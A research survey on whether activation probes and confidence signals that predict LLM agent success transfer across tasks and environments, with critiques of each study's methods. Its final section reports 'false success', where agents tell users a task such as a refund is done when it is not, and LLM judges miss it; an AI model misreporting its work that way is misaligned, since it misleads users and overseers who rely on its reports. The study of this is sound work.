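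Task difficulty could explain the signal that remains when the probes look many steps ahead, since even the bug report and the repository's name predict success to some extent. To show that the model anticipates its own edits, the experimenters would need to count only cases where the agent changes the code during those k steps, and compare successful changes with unsuccessful ones. The transfer test covered only the current state, so it is still unknown whether the look-ahead probes work on the other benchmark.

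### Counting back from a failure in ALFWorld

*Goal-Drift Probes*, a 2026 paper, tested whether a probe trained on some types of household task in ALFWorld works on others, using an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its linear probe predicted failure three steps in advance with an AUROC of 0.989, and the average on held-out task types was 0.99. The AUROC was 0.88 to 0.91 on two separately collected batches of runs and 0.88 to 0.90 on a different set of ALFWorld games. The method also worked for Llama-3-8B-Instruct (0.97 to 0.98), but this is a replication in another model, not a transfer.

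This pattern is odd because a new type of task should be a bigger change than a new batch of runs. The new type did not lower the probe's score, but the new batches raised the share of wrongly ordered pairs from about 1 in 90 to between 1 in 11 and 1 in 8. Something particular to the original collection may have helped the probe, perhaps the typical length of its failed runs. The scores of around 0.9 are probably the better guide to how the probe would do on fresh runs.

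Predicting failure "three steps in advance" also requires a way of choosing the step to predict from. Counting back from the end of a failed run would leak the run's final length, as does placing checkpoints at a percentage of the run. In ALFWorld, that length can reveal a lot about the outcome. *Within-Episode Failure Recovery in LLM Agents via Progress-Gated Dual-Process Routing* (Kadu and Krishnan, 2026) describes an agent that has to put a clean mug on a coffee table. At step 3 it wrongly decides that the mug is in a cabinet. It then opens one cabinet after another, including one it has already tried, and makes no progress before it runs out of steps at step 55.

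If an agent makes a mistake at step 3 and the run fails at step 55, a probe reading taken three steps before the failure comes at step 52. The agent's context then contains dozens of fruitless actions, and most successful runs would have ended long before. A probe could separate this state from a successful run almost perfectly without detecting the mistake at step 3, when a warning would have been most useful. If "failure" instead means the first action that goes wrong, the readings come earlier, but the experimenter has to pick comparable steps in successful runs, and that choice can also leak information about the outcome.

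*Goal-Drift Probes* partly checks for this problem by removing all linear information about the step number from the activations, which left an AUROC of at least 0.939 at every layer. But this correction leaves nonlinear effects of the step number in place, and it wouldn't remove signs of repetition, since an agent can be stuck at step 10 or working well at step 30.

Some of those signs are visible in the text. *ARLArena* (2026), a study of agent behaviour during reinforcement learning, reports that failed ALFWorld runs often consist of prolonged navigation with few object interactions, while successful runs more often move on to examining, opening and taking things. The probe in *Goal-Drift Probes* scored far above a behavioural baseline, which is evidence that it doesn't rely only on visible signs. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the baseline could detect repeated actions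 and a lack of object interactions.

Probes score lower when readings are counted forward from the start of a run. Ruan and colleagues also used a Qwen-2.5-7B agent in ALFWorld, and their early probes had an AUROC of 0.815. Their runs covered 20 tasks from each of the six types, so the probes may have reached that score partly by telling hard types from easy ones. Every type could appear in both training and test data, and Ruan and colleagues suggest testing on held-out types next. The gap between 0.815 and 0.989 would be expected if most of the signal appears only after the agent is already stuck, but the two experiments also differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

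*Goal-Drift Probes* also compares the directions associated with different kinds of failure. The cosine between any two of them is at least 0.79, which the paper interprets as a single "about-to-fail" axis. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have a cosine close to 0, so these directions clearly have something in common, but the cosine doesn't show what it is.

If each direction separates one kind of failure from the same set of successes, anything that distinguishes those successes from failures in general will enter every direction. Suppose each direction is the sum of a shared part of length 2 and a part of its own of length 1, with all these parts at right angles. Each direction then has length √5, and the cosine between two of them is

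(2 × 2) / (√5 × √5) = 0.8

The shared part of the directions could be a general representation of failure, or it could reflect a long and repetitive history. Comparing the directions again using only readings from the same early step would help distinguish these explanations.

### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks in ScienceWorld

*From Actions to Understanding* covers both ScienceWorld and ALFWorld but does not test probes from one environment in the other. It fine-tuned Llama-2-7B separately on expert demonstrations from each environment, then trained new probes in each for every layer and time step. The two agents therefore had different weights, so moving a probe from one to the other would have changed the model as well as the environment.

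The paper tested only one shift, between two splits of ScienceWorld. The familiar test set had 360 tasks the agent had seen during fine-tuning, or variations of them. The unfamiliar set had 165 tasks with new combinations of objects, new layouts or new scientific concepts. ALFWorld had a single test set. The table gives accuracy in percent for an early layer and the last one. Results for the two middle layers in the paper are broadly similar.

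| Test set | Layer | Step 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld, familiar | 8 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 83 | 91 | 91 | 100 |
| ScienceWorld, familiar | 32 | 100 | 93 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 92 | 91 | 91 | 100 |
| ScienceWorld, unfamiliar | 8 | 100 | 92 | 100 | 94 | 92 | 80 | 75 | 75 | 50 |
| ScienceWorld, unfamiliar | 32 | 100 | 92 | 100 | 94 | 92 | 73 | 75 | 75 | 100 |
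| ALFWorld | 8 | 95 | 85 | 75 | 75 | 60 | 80 | 75 | 70 | 75 |
| ALFWorld | 32 | 95 | 85 | 75 | 85 | 80 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 75 |

The probes seem to be nearly as accurate on unfamiliar tasks as on familiar ones up to step 6, and less accurate after that, but each accuracy was probably calculated from very few examples. Every ALFWorld accuracy is a multiple of 5%, as it would be with 20 examples per step. On unfamiliar ScienceWorld tasks at step 10, every layer scores either 50% or 100%, which is consistent with two examples. The labelling method leaves ambiguous steps unlabelled, which may be why hundreds of tasks produced so few examples.

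Accuracy can also look high when most examples have the same outcome. The paper also reports F1 scores, which combine the share of predicted successes that are real with the share of real successes that the probe finds. The captions of the two ScienceWorld F1 tables appear to be swapped, because as printed they pair 100% accuracy with an impossible F1 of 0.67. With the captions swapped back, the accuracy and F1 for unfamiliar tasks at step 7 imply that at least 73% of the examples were successes. The probes were right 73% to 80% of the time, so always predicting success would have been about as accurate. These results are compatible with good transfer to unfamiliar tasks, but there are too few of them to establish it.

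The paper suggests that scores are lower on ALFWorld because it rewards only finished tasks, while ScienceWorld gives partial credit for sub-goals. If so, moving a probe between these two fairly similar text worlds would also change what counts as success.

### From constructed examples to live agents

A probe can fail even when the environment stays the same. *Claim Laundering* studies decision models, which are small language models that choose an agent's next action from a fixed list of options. Its probes use a decision model's activations to predict whether the agent's last action took effect, not whether the whole run succeeds. The probes had an AUROC of 1.00 on ALFWorld tasks and WebShop goals left out of training. A classifier that saw only the text did equally well, because failed actions leave obvious traces in both environments, such as the reply "Nothing happens."

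The experimenters had made those examples by editing the agent's record and the environment's reply. They then installed such a probe in live agents, where it could block a purchase in WebShop or a move to the next sub-task in ALFWorld if the last action seemed to have failed. To make failures frequent enough to study, they made 30% of the relevant actions fail silently. The table gives the percentage of tasks the agents completed.

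| Condition | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| No probe | 42.5 | 8.5 |
| Probe trained on constructed examples | 58.2 | 2.5 |
| Probe trained on the agent's own states | 61.2 | 13.5 |
| Random vetoes, about as frequent as in the row above | 58.2 | 4.5 |

In WebShop, the probe trained on constructed examples blocked 95% of purchases and made the agent worse than it was without a probe. In ALFWorld, it did no better than random vetoes. Random vetoes help there because most of the vetoed moves follow a real failure, and retrying is nearly always right. *Claim Laundering* attributes the problem to differences in the agent's history. A live agent writes a thought at every step and visits pages in sequences that the constructed examples don't contain. Training on states recorded from the agent, 148 in ALFWorld and 480 in WebShop, gave the results in the third row, although the advantage over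 random vetoes in ALFWorld is within the noise.

A misplaced threshold could explain why nearly every purchase was blocked, even if the ranking was still intact. A related test on phones shows that ranking can also get worse. Probes trained on real screen descriptions had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.80 on apps left out of training, while a probe trained on synthetic templates reached only 0.63 on real screens.

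## Transfer across mathematics, logic, code and factual questions

Researchers have tested probe transfer across many more subjects in single-turn tasks than in agent environments. In a single-turn task, the model reads a question and writes a reply without any feedback from an environment. The activations reflect only the question and the model's own text, so a probe cannot rely on an error message or a failed test. A grader usually compares a single answer with a reference. These experiments can show whether a model represents correctness similarly across subjects, but they are much weaker evidence about agents, which have tools, long histories and outcomes that may come dozens of steps later.

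### An early test on ten datasets

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained linear probes on four models with seven or eight billion parameters. Their ten datasets included trivia, film roles, pronoun puzzles, film reviews and mathematics. The probes read the tokens that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. When trained and tested on the same dataset, the probes for Mistral-7B-Instruct reached an AUROC of 0.85 on TriviaQA and 0.92 on mathematics. The best score that required no training, the lowest output score the model gave to any token of its answer, reached 0.75 and 0.71.

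When the experimenters moved the probes between datasets, most scores stayed above 0.5 but rarely beat the untrained score. The exceptions were mostly between tasks that need similar skills, such as two datasets that both test recall of facts. Transfer between TriviaQA and mathematics was better in one direction than the other, and the experimenters could not explain why.

Two features of the test made transfer look better than it was. The experimenters chose the layer and token using the target dataset, and they reported the larger of the AUROC and 1 minus the AUROC, so a backwards ranking counted as a success. Reporting the larger value gives even useless probes an average score above 0.5. If their true AUROCs scatter around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average reported score is 0.58.

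Orgad and colleagues conclude that models represent truthfulness in several skill-specific ways instead of one universal way, and that the little transfer they saw probably came from information already in the output probabilities. But a model could have one shared estimate of correctness that also shapes its output probabilities. A transferred probe that read this estimate would match the untrained score without beating it. The result is therefore stronger evidence that transferred probes add little in practice than that models lack a shared signal.

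### From trivia to other facts

Later results on factual questions were more encouraging. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) read the activations at the end of the question, before the model wrote anything. They subtracted the average activation for questions the model got wrong from the average for questions it got right, rather than fitting weights. The difference is the success direction, and a new question's score is how far its activation lies along that direction.

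They found this direction on TriviaQA for six models, then applied it to five other datasets. Three contain factual questions about which country a city is in, what year a notable person was born, and which country won an Olympic event. The other two are simple sums and GSM8K.

| Model | TriviaQA (native) | Cities | Birth years | Medals | Simple sums | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.804 | 0.732 | 0.722 | 0.680 | 0.858 | 0.534 |
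| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.826 | 0.880 | 0.708 | 0.770 | 0.835 | 0.499 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.758 | 0.842 | 0.800 | 0.586 | 0.837 | 0.601 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.735 | 0.879 | 0.825 | 0.638 | 0.847 | 0.552 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.796 | 0.880 | 0.760 | 0.645 | 0.782 | 0.579 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.734 | 0.840 | 0.680 | 0.670 | 0.844 | 0.578 |

The direction transferred well to cities and simple sums, fairly well to birth years, less well to medals and hardly at all to GSM8K.

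The experimenters also trained a classifier on a separate text encoder's vectors for the same trivia questions. This classifier outperformed the direction on TriviaQA for five of the six models, but the direction did better in 23 of 24 comparisons on the four targets other than GSM8K. This is good evidence that the activations contain information about the model's abilities that is harder to get from the question's wording.

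A second baseline was the model's own stated confidence, as a percentage. It usually performed much worse than the direction, but on simple sums with the 70B model, the paper's largest, it scored 0.913 and the direction scored 0.835. The paper's claim that the direction led by 28 to 39 points on simple sums is therefore wrong for that model.

The direction may detect something closer to familiarity than to correctness. Some models answered "I don't know" to some questions, which counted as wrong, and those questions got the lowest scores. Among the people whose birth years Mistral 7B gave correctly, Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein had the highest scores. Familiarity with a name would help predict success on questions about people, cities and perhaps Olympic events, but not on math word problems. Each model also answered each question only once, so every comparison was between different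 questions, and difficulty could explain the scores.

### Why trivia did not help with GSM8K

A direction trained on GSM8K classified 65% to 67% of its questions correctly, so there is some signal to find, but the trivia direction got only about 50%. These figures seem to weight right and wrong answers equally, so 50% is guessing. A misplaced threshold could explain part of the gap. On simple sums, the trivia direction for the 70B model classified only 52% correctly, despite an AUROC of 0.835. On GSM8K, though, the trivia direction's AUROCs are also low, so it ranks the questions poorly too.

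The choice of layer explains some of this. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues chose each model's layer using trivia questions. At the best layer for GSM8K, the AUROC rises from 0.499 to 0.625 for the 70B model and from 0.602 to 0.678 for Qwen. These results are not zero-shot, because the layer is selected using GSM8K, but they suggest some overlap between trivia and GSM8K.

The models also answered only 11% to 44% of the GSM8K questions correctly, which is very low for a 70B model and suggests that they mostly answered without written reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Llama 3.1 8B solved 85% of GSM8K with written reasoning and 9% without it. The probes may therefore have failed to transfer mostly because GSM8K tested whether the models could do several steps of arithmetic without writing them down, which is a different skill from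 working through a problem in writing.

### Mathematics and logic in reasoning models

Probes seem to transfer much better to mathematics when they read the activations after the model has worked out an answer. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied models that reason at length and often reach several answers before settling on one. The researchers split the reasoning wherever the model changed course, for example at the word "wait", and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge the answer at the end of each part. The probe read the last layer's activations at the last token of each part and predicted whether that answer was correct. The probe could be a small neural network, but a linear probe was often selected in the search for the best settings.

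This is the single-turn setting closest to an agent run because the model can be wrong at one point and right later, although it gets no feedback from an environment. The table shows AUROCs for probes transferred between GSM8K, MATH and KnowLogic, a set of multiple-choice logic questions.

| Model | GSM8K to MATH | MATH to GSM8K | Logic to GSM8K | Logic to MATH | GSM8K to logic | MATH to logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
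| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 |

Probes transferred well between the two mathematics datasets for every model except QwQ-32B, the only one of the six trained with reinforcement learning. The others were trained on examples of another model's reasoning. One model isn't enough to tell whether the training method matters, but most current agents were also trained with reinforcement learning.

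Zhang and colleagues describe transfer from logic to mathematics as unstable, and it does vary a lot between models. But for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the model they emphasise, the logic probe's ranking transfers fairly well. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset reach AUROCs of 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH and 0.67 on logic. The logic probe keeps 84% of the native signal on GSM8K and 71% on MATH, and scores higher on mathematics than on logic.

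Its probabilities are much worse. The average gap between predicted and actual accuracy is 0.17 on GSM8K and 0.19 on MATH, compared with 0.05 and 0.03 for the native probes. (We can't do the same calculation of signal kept for the other models from the paper's transfer tables, because those tables repeat the native scores of R1-Distill-Llama-8B.)

The study also tested transfer to AIME, where logic probes scored between 0.68 and 0.91. But the AIME test set had at most 30 problems, so differences between those scores mean little.

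These results do not show what the probes detect. A reasoning model often checks its answer, and an answer it has reached twice is probably more likely to be right. A probe that detected only repeated answers could therefore transfer between logic and mathematics. Zhang and colleagues did not compare the transferred probes with output probabilities or with simple features of the text, such as how many times the current answer had appeared.

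### Transfer between 25 reasoning tasks

The largest transfer matrices come from *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, which covers 25 tasks in arithmetic, logic, tracking events and objects, spatial reasoning, cause and common sense, and language. Its probes do not judge whether the model's own answer is right. The experimenters made the labels as follows:

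1. The model reasons through a question in writing, and the experimenters store its activations at every token it generates.
2. They ask the same question again, this time telling the model to give only the answer. At the last token of this prompt, they replace the activation with one of the stored ones.
3. If the model now answers correctly, the stored activation is labelled "recovering". Otherwise it is labelled "failed".

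The probe separates recovering activations, which lead to the correct answer, from failed ones. Reasoning that ends in the wrong answer can still contain recovering activations. In one arithmetic problem, the written reasoning ended in 80, but some of its activations led to the correct answer, 48. So the probe is closer to testing whether a moment in the reasoning contains something useful than to forecasting success.

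Each matrix has 600 cells off the diagonal. For both models, 587 of them are above 0.5, but most of the scores are modest.

| Average AUROC | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same task (native) | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Different task, same type of reasoning | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Different type of reasoning | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Control that knows only the position, different task | 0.52 | 0.51 |

Averaged over all pairs of tasks, the transferred probes have an AUROC of 0.66 for Llama and 0.63 for Qwen, so they keep about 49% and 44% of the native signal. The type of reasoning changes the AUROC by only about 0.05.

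Earlier tokens are more often recovering than later ones, so a probe might transfer by learning position alone. The control in the last row tests this by shuffling the labels among activations at the same position, so that a probe can learn only how often tokens at each position are recovering. Probes trained on the shuffled labels barely transferred, which rules out position as the main explanation.

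For Llama, transfer was particularly weak between arithmetic and the other types, at 0.55 to 0.63 in either direction, compared with 0.62 to 0.75 among the other types. The paper suggests that arithmetic may need more computation steps. But the three arithmetic tasks are also the only ones with numeric answers, so the answer format could explain the weak transfer.

I think the paper pays too little attention to format here, because the experimenters counted a reply with no readable answer as failed. Some activations may make the model produce a letter or a "yes", which will sometimes be right, while others make it produce something unreadable. A probe that detected this difference would transfer between multiple-choice tasks but less well to arithmetic. Rescoring the probes without the unreadable replies would test this.

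The experimenters also tried to use the difference between the two kinds of activation to improve the model's answers. They built a direction for each question from its own recovering and failed activations. Turning the activation at the end of the prompt towards this direction raised the accuracy of immediate answers from 46% to 85% for Llama and from 52% to 86% for Qwen. Building these directions requires knowing the right answer in advance, since the labels depend on it. When the experimenters averaged the directions over all questions in a task, accuracy was 46% and 50%, no better than with no change, so adding what the recovering activations share across questions was not enough to produce correct answers.

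### Code: predicting the program and predicting the verdict

Campos and colleagues had Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b write up to ten programs per problem and then judge each program with a "Yes" or "No". One target is whether the program passes its tests, and the other is whether the model's verdict is right. The two differ when the model rejects a faulty program, because the verdict is then right even though the program is wrong.

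The tests covered transfer between LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench in both directions. They also covered transfer between Python, C++ and Java, with different problems in the training and test data.

Besides an ordinary linear probe, they tested a "value probe", which uses only the values along six directions in activation space. They searched for directions that control the verdict, meaning that copying the values along them from one program's judgement into another's changes the second verdict to match the first. The table gives AUROCs after each shift, with Qwen3-Coder first and gpt-oss second.

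| Target | Signal | LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench | BigCodeBench to LiveCodeBench | New language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program correct | Output probability | 0.650 / 0.648 | 0.815 / 0.721 | 0.755 / 0.691 |
| Program correct | Linear probe | 0.656 / 0.575 | 0.697 / 0.690 | 0.790 / 0.693 |
| Program correct | Value probe | 0.642 / 0.638 | 0.815 / 0.712 | 0.810 / 0.666 |
| Verdict correct | Output probability | 0.552 / 0.598 | 0.669 / 0.544 | 0.643 / 0.536 |
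| Verdict correct | Linear probe | 0.480 / 0.478 | 0.516 / 0.476 | 0.668 / 0.668 |
| Verdict correct | Value probe | 0.485 / 0.599 | 0.695 / 0.605 | 0.728 / 0.646 |

For program correctness, every signal kept some predictive power, but the trained ones were little better than output probability. Under language shift, the value probe led by about 0.05 for Qwen3-Coder, while no trained method was significantly ahead for gpt-oss.

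Much of the information that transferred was about the problem. Without a shift, a probe that read Qwen3-Coder's activations before it had written any code reached an AUROC of 0.891, about the same as one that read the finished program (0.895). With a new language, the scores fell to 0.755 and 0.795. Among programs for the same problem, all the methods in the table scored only 0.58 to 0.64 after a change of language, which is above chance but well below the pooled scores.

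The linear probe for verdicts did no better than guessing on a new benchmark. This looks like strong evidence against a shared signal, but the probe may have learned a shortcut. From the paper's figures for gpt-oss, we can work out roughly how its verdicts divide up per 1,000 programs:

| Verdict and test result | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, passes (verdict right) | 399 | 253 |
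| Accepted, fails (verdict wrong) | 47 | 173 |
| Rejected, fails (verdict right) | 149 | 369 |
| Rejected, passes (verdict wrong) | 405 | 205 |

On LiveCodeBench, gpt-oss is right about 89% of the programs it accepts but only 27% of those it rejects. A probe could predict whether the verdict is right just by detecting whether it is "Yes", which would give an AUROC of about 0.81, close to the native probe's 0.829. On BigCodeBench, acceptances are right slightly less often than rejections, so the same shortcut would score about 0.47, close to the transferred probe's 0.478.

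For Qwen3-Coder, the probe trained on BigCodeBench may be using a similar shortcut, since the model's rejections there are right more often than its acceptances. A probe that only detected a "No" would score about 0.61 on BigCodeBench and 0.48 on LiveCodeBench, close to the actual scores of 0.639 and 0.516. This shortcut does not explain the results of the probe trained on LiveCodeBench, where Qwen3-Coder's acceptances and rejections are about equally reliable.

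The shortcut of detecting a "Yes" would also work across programming languages for gpt-oss, which rejects many good programs in all three. It would score between 0.64 and 0.77. So task similarity might have little to do with why probes transfer better between languages than between benchmarks.

The value probe can't use this shortcut in the same way. For verdicts, its score depends on how strongly the six numbers indicate either answer, not on which one. This may be why it did better than the linear probe in all four benchmark transfers, though one lead was only 0.005. Its clearest success was with Qwen3-Coder under language shift, where it beat the best other method by 0.042 on average. Random sets of six directions did much worse, so the advantage doesn't come just from using fewer numbers.

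### The pattern by domain

Probes transfer best between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling different kinds of facts or solving two sets of mathematics problems. Between less similar tasks, they usually do better than chance, but often only slightly.

Transfer is hardest to characterize for mathematics. A direction learned from trivia questions fails on GSM8K, and arithmetic is only weakly linked to the other reasoning tasks, yet probes trained on logic can work well on mathematics in reasoning models. This may be because the trivia probe read the activations before the model started on the problem, while the probes on reasoning models read them just after the model reached an answer. Reading activations at both points in one model, on the same trivia, logic and mathematics questions, would show whether timing or subject matters more. If timing matters, transfer between agent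 environments would be worth testing late in a run as well as at the start.

The studies with more optimistic results used weaker baselines. Orgad and colleagues and Campos and colleagues compared transferred probes with output probabilities, and the probes were rarely much better. The tests on trivia, on reasoning models and on the 25 reasoning tasks did not include this comparison. I would expect it to reduce some of the probes' apparent advantage, though the trivia direction's lead over the text classifier is hard to dismiss.

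Most of the studies also do not compare correct and incorrect answers to the same question. Campos and colleagues do, and two of the other studies already have suitable data, because their reasoning traces contain both positive and negative examples for the same question. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and found that a probe trained on the same dataset could pick out correct answers even when the model usually gave wrong ones. They did not repeat this with a probe trained on another dataset, which would have been a much better test of whether a general signal of correctness exists.

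## Transfer between unlike agent environments

No published experiment seems to have trained a success probe in one kind of agent environment, such as bug repair, and tested it unchanged in a very different one, such as shopping. There is also no transfer matrix that covers coding, web, mathematics and tool use for a single agent. Ruan and colleagues, who trained probes in TextCraft, WebShop and ALFWorld, write that zero-shot transfer "remains untested". The nearest evidence comes from predictors that don't use activations and from probes that judge a single step. Most of it suggests that these predictors learn signs of success specific to the environment they were trained in, although signals based on the model's own confidence transfer fairly well.

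### Probes that nobody has moved yet

*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) reports an experiment close to the missing one. Three coding models worked in three environments, where they ran shell commands in Bash, queried databases in SQL, or wrote and tested Python functions. Each run had at most ten turns. The probe averages the final-layer activations from the end of each action in a run, excluding the final submission. It then compresses the average to 64 numbers and predicts success from them.

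The table gives native AUROCs. The figures in brackets are for a classifier that uses only the probabilities the model assigned to its own tokens.

| Model | Bash | SQL | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 0.814 (0.743) | 0.842 (0.743) | 0.711 (0.655) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.704 (0.575) | 0.837 (0.800) | 0.718 (0.684) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 0.650 (0.698) | 0.788 (0.726) | 0.784 (0.645) |

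The activation probe outperforms the output probabilities in eight of the nine cases, so the activations seem to contain information that those probabilities don't. But each model attempted each task only once, so task difficulty could explain much of the signal.

Mammen and colleagues do not report testing whether their probes transfer between the three environments, although their recordings would allow it. The layer, token position and training method are the same everywhere, so the test would only require applying each probe to the other two environments, which would give 18 new scores across the three models. The results for Bash would be rough, because it has only 200 tasks, compared with 1,014 for SQL.

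Bash, SQL and Python are all forms of coding. The recordings from Ruan and colleagues would allow a test of transfer between less similar environments, from crafting items in TextCraft to shopping in WebShop. Each model's probes use the same layer in both environments, and the repeated attempts at each task would make it possible to calculate a within-task AUROC.

### A lesson about failure that stayed on the phone

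*Claim Laundering* runs the same decision models on phones, in ALFWorld and in WebShop. Its probes detect whether the last action took effect, but the paper does not test them for transfer between these environments. It does test whether fine-tuning on phones helps in the other two.

The researchers trained a small set of extra weights in the model decider-4b, using 2,755 phone examples labelled with whether the last action had worked. They then tested the model on failed actions that the agent's record described as successful. The table gives the percentage of these failures after which the model still stopped, moved on or bought the product.

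| Fine-tuned on | Phones | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91 | 90 | 100 |
| Phones only | 47 | 91 | 100 |
| All three, 1,000 examples each | 89 | 0 | 0 |
| All three, with all the phone examples | 47 | 0.3 | 0 |

Fine-tuning on phone data worked well for new phone apps but did not help in other environments. In WebShop, the model's ranking of successful and failed actions also barely changed, with an AUROC of 0.48 compared with 0.46 before. In ALFWorld, the AUROC after phone training was 0.92, so the model ranked actions well and the 91% mostly reflects a badly placed threshold.

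The paper concludes that the model learned how failure looks on a phone screen, not a general rule to trust its observations over claims in the record. The results fit that conclusion, but they don't show that the model lacks a shared signal of failure. If cues specific to phone screens were enough to reduce the loss, training could have succeeded without finding such a signal. The last row shows that one model can learn to detect failure in all three environments when it has enough examples from each.

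### Confidence moved between benchmarks

Output probabilities have an advantage over activations for transfer, because a low probability means roughly the same thing in every environment. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) summarised each agent run in 48 features, most of them computed from these probabilities. The features include how confidence changes from step to step, how steady it is within a step, and its level at the first and last steps. They then used a linear classifier to predict success from these features.

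The agents answered questions by writing Python code that called tools. The table shows how a sparse version of the classifier performed on another benchmark without retraining. The calibration error is the average gap between the predicted and actual success rates.

| Source | Target | Native AUROC | Transferred AUROC | Native calibration error | Transferred calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
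| SimpleQA (facts) | HotpotQA (linked facts) | 0.729 | 0.732 | 0.082 | 0.070 |
| SimpleQA | StrategyQA (yes or no) | 0.665 | 0.681 | 0.055 | 0.064 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA (advanced science) | 0.706 | 0.629 | 0.102 | 0.304 |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | MATH500 | 0.816 | 0.792 | 0.048 | 0.081 |
| MMLU-Pro | HLE (very hard questions) | 0.644 | 0.645 | 0.031 | 0.504 |
| MMLU-Pro | StrategyQA | 0.665 | 0.689 | 0.055 | 0.028 |

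In five of the six transfers, the transferred classifier ranks runs about as well as one trained on the target environment. The exception is the transfer from SimpleQA to GPQA, where the classifier keeps 63% of its signal. The predicted probabilities transfer much less reliably. On HLE, the transferred classifier ranks runs as well as one trained on HLE, but its probabilities are off by 50 percentage points on average. The agents probably solved only about a tenth of the HLE questions, so a classifier trained on easier questions predicts far too many successes.

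The hardest test was GAIA, a benchmark of open-ended tasks that need planning and several tools. A classifier trained on the seven other benchmarks together reached an AUROC of 0.647. The best classifier trained on GAIA itself reached 0.686, and those trained on a single domain reached about 0.62. The average log-probability of the agent's last step, which needs no training, reached 0.607, about 0.04 below the jointly trained classifier.

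Zhang and colleagues emphasise that the jointly trained classifier had the lowest calibration error on GAIA, at 0.118. But its Brier score was 0.245, only slightly better than the 0.250 it would get by predicting 50% for every run. A classifier can have a low calibration error by keeping its predictions close to the average success rate, even if they barely help identify which runs will succeed.

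All eight benchmarks involve answering questions, so these results don't cover bug repair, shopping or household tasks, but they set a baseline that a transferred activation probe should have to beat. By contrast, the text-based network from Gill and colleagues did worse on every new benchmark than the same network with random weights. That network used the content of actions and replies, which changes between environments much more than confidence does.

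### Failure looks different from outside

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, uses the term "false success" for cases where an agent claims to have finished a task but the environment shows that it hasn't. For example, an airline agent may tell a customer that a refund is on its way when the database contains no refund.

The study covers 9,876 runs from tau2-bench, of which 1,730 failed. Advani sorted the failures by looking for phrases such as "successfully" or "I cannot" in the agent's last message. These labels matched human judgment in 91.5% of the 200 cases checked. In AppWorld, agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish, so Advani used that record instead.

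| Setting | Failed runs | False success | Admitted failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench, airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| tau2-bench, retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| tau2-bench, telephone company | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| AppWorld | 1,879 | 76% | 24% | none |

The AppWorld figure isn't directly comparable with the others. It leaves out two of the four agent designs, which record "success" whenever they finish, and 3,120 runs that ended without any record. The models also differ, and the share of failures that were false successes depends heavily on the model. On tau2-bench, it ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

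The low figure for the telephone company is more informative. In those tasks, the customer can check whether the service works, which may stop the agent from claiming too much. Or the phrases Advani looked for may suit refunds and bookings better than telephone repairs. But even if every unclear case were a false success, the share would be only 21%, less than half the share in the other two domains.

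These differences could strongly affect a transferred success probe. Suppose a probe detects only whether the agent has admitted failure, and no successful run contains such an admission. If a share h of the failed runs do, the probe orders that share of the pairs correctly and ties on the rest, so

AUROC = h + (1 − h)/2 = (1 + h)/2

With the shares in the table, the probe would score 0.64 in retail, 0.69 in airline and 0.90 in the telephone tasks. These scores would be lower if some successful runs also contained such language, for example because company policy required the agent to refuse. The probe would seem to transfer very well from retail to the telephone tasks but only partly in the other direction, although it detects the same thing in both. A transfer test late in a run should therefore give the probe's scores for false successes and admitted failures separately.

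Language models used as judges are poor at detecting false successes. On tau2-bench, Advani tested five judges with several prompts, and the best combination distinguished false successes from real ones with an AUROC of 0.64. The judges scored between 0.18 and 0.30 at distinguishing false successes from admitted failures, because they treated confident closing statements as evidence of success. On AppWorld, three of the judges used the record of the agent's calls to the apps to distinguish false successes from admitted failures, and the best score was 0.54. Advani suggests that they took long sequences of calls as a sign of completion. None of the judges is a current model, so newer ones may do better.

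Simple classifiers worked much better within each benchmark, but they used different evidence. On tau2-bench, a classifier based on the words of the closing message reached 0.85 on new tasks. On AppWorld, a classifier based on the sequence of app calls reached 0.95. False successes on AppWorld typically contained many calls that only looked up data, such as repeated requests for a list of payments. Admitted failures more often contained repeated attempts to change something, such as placing the same order two or three times.

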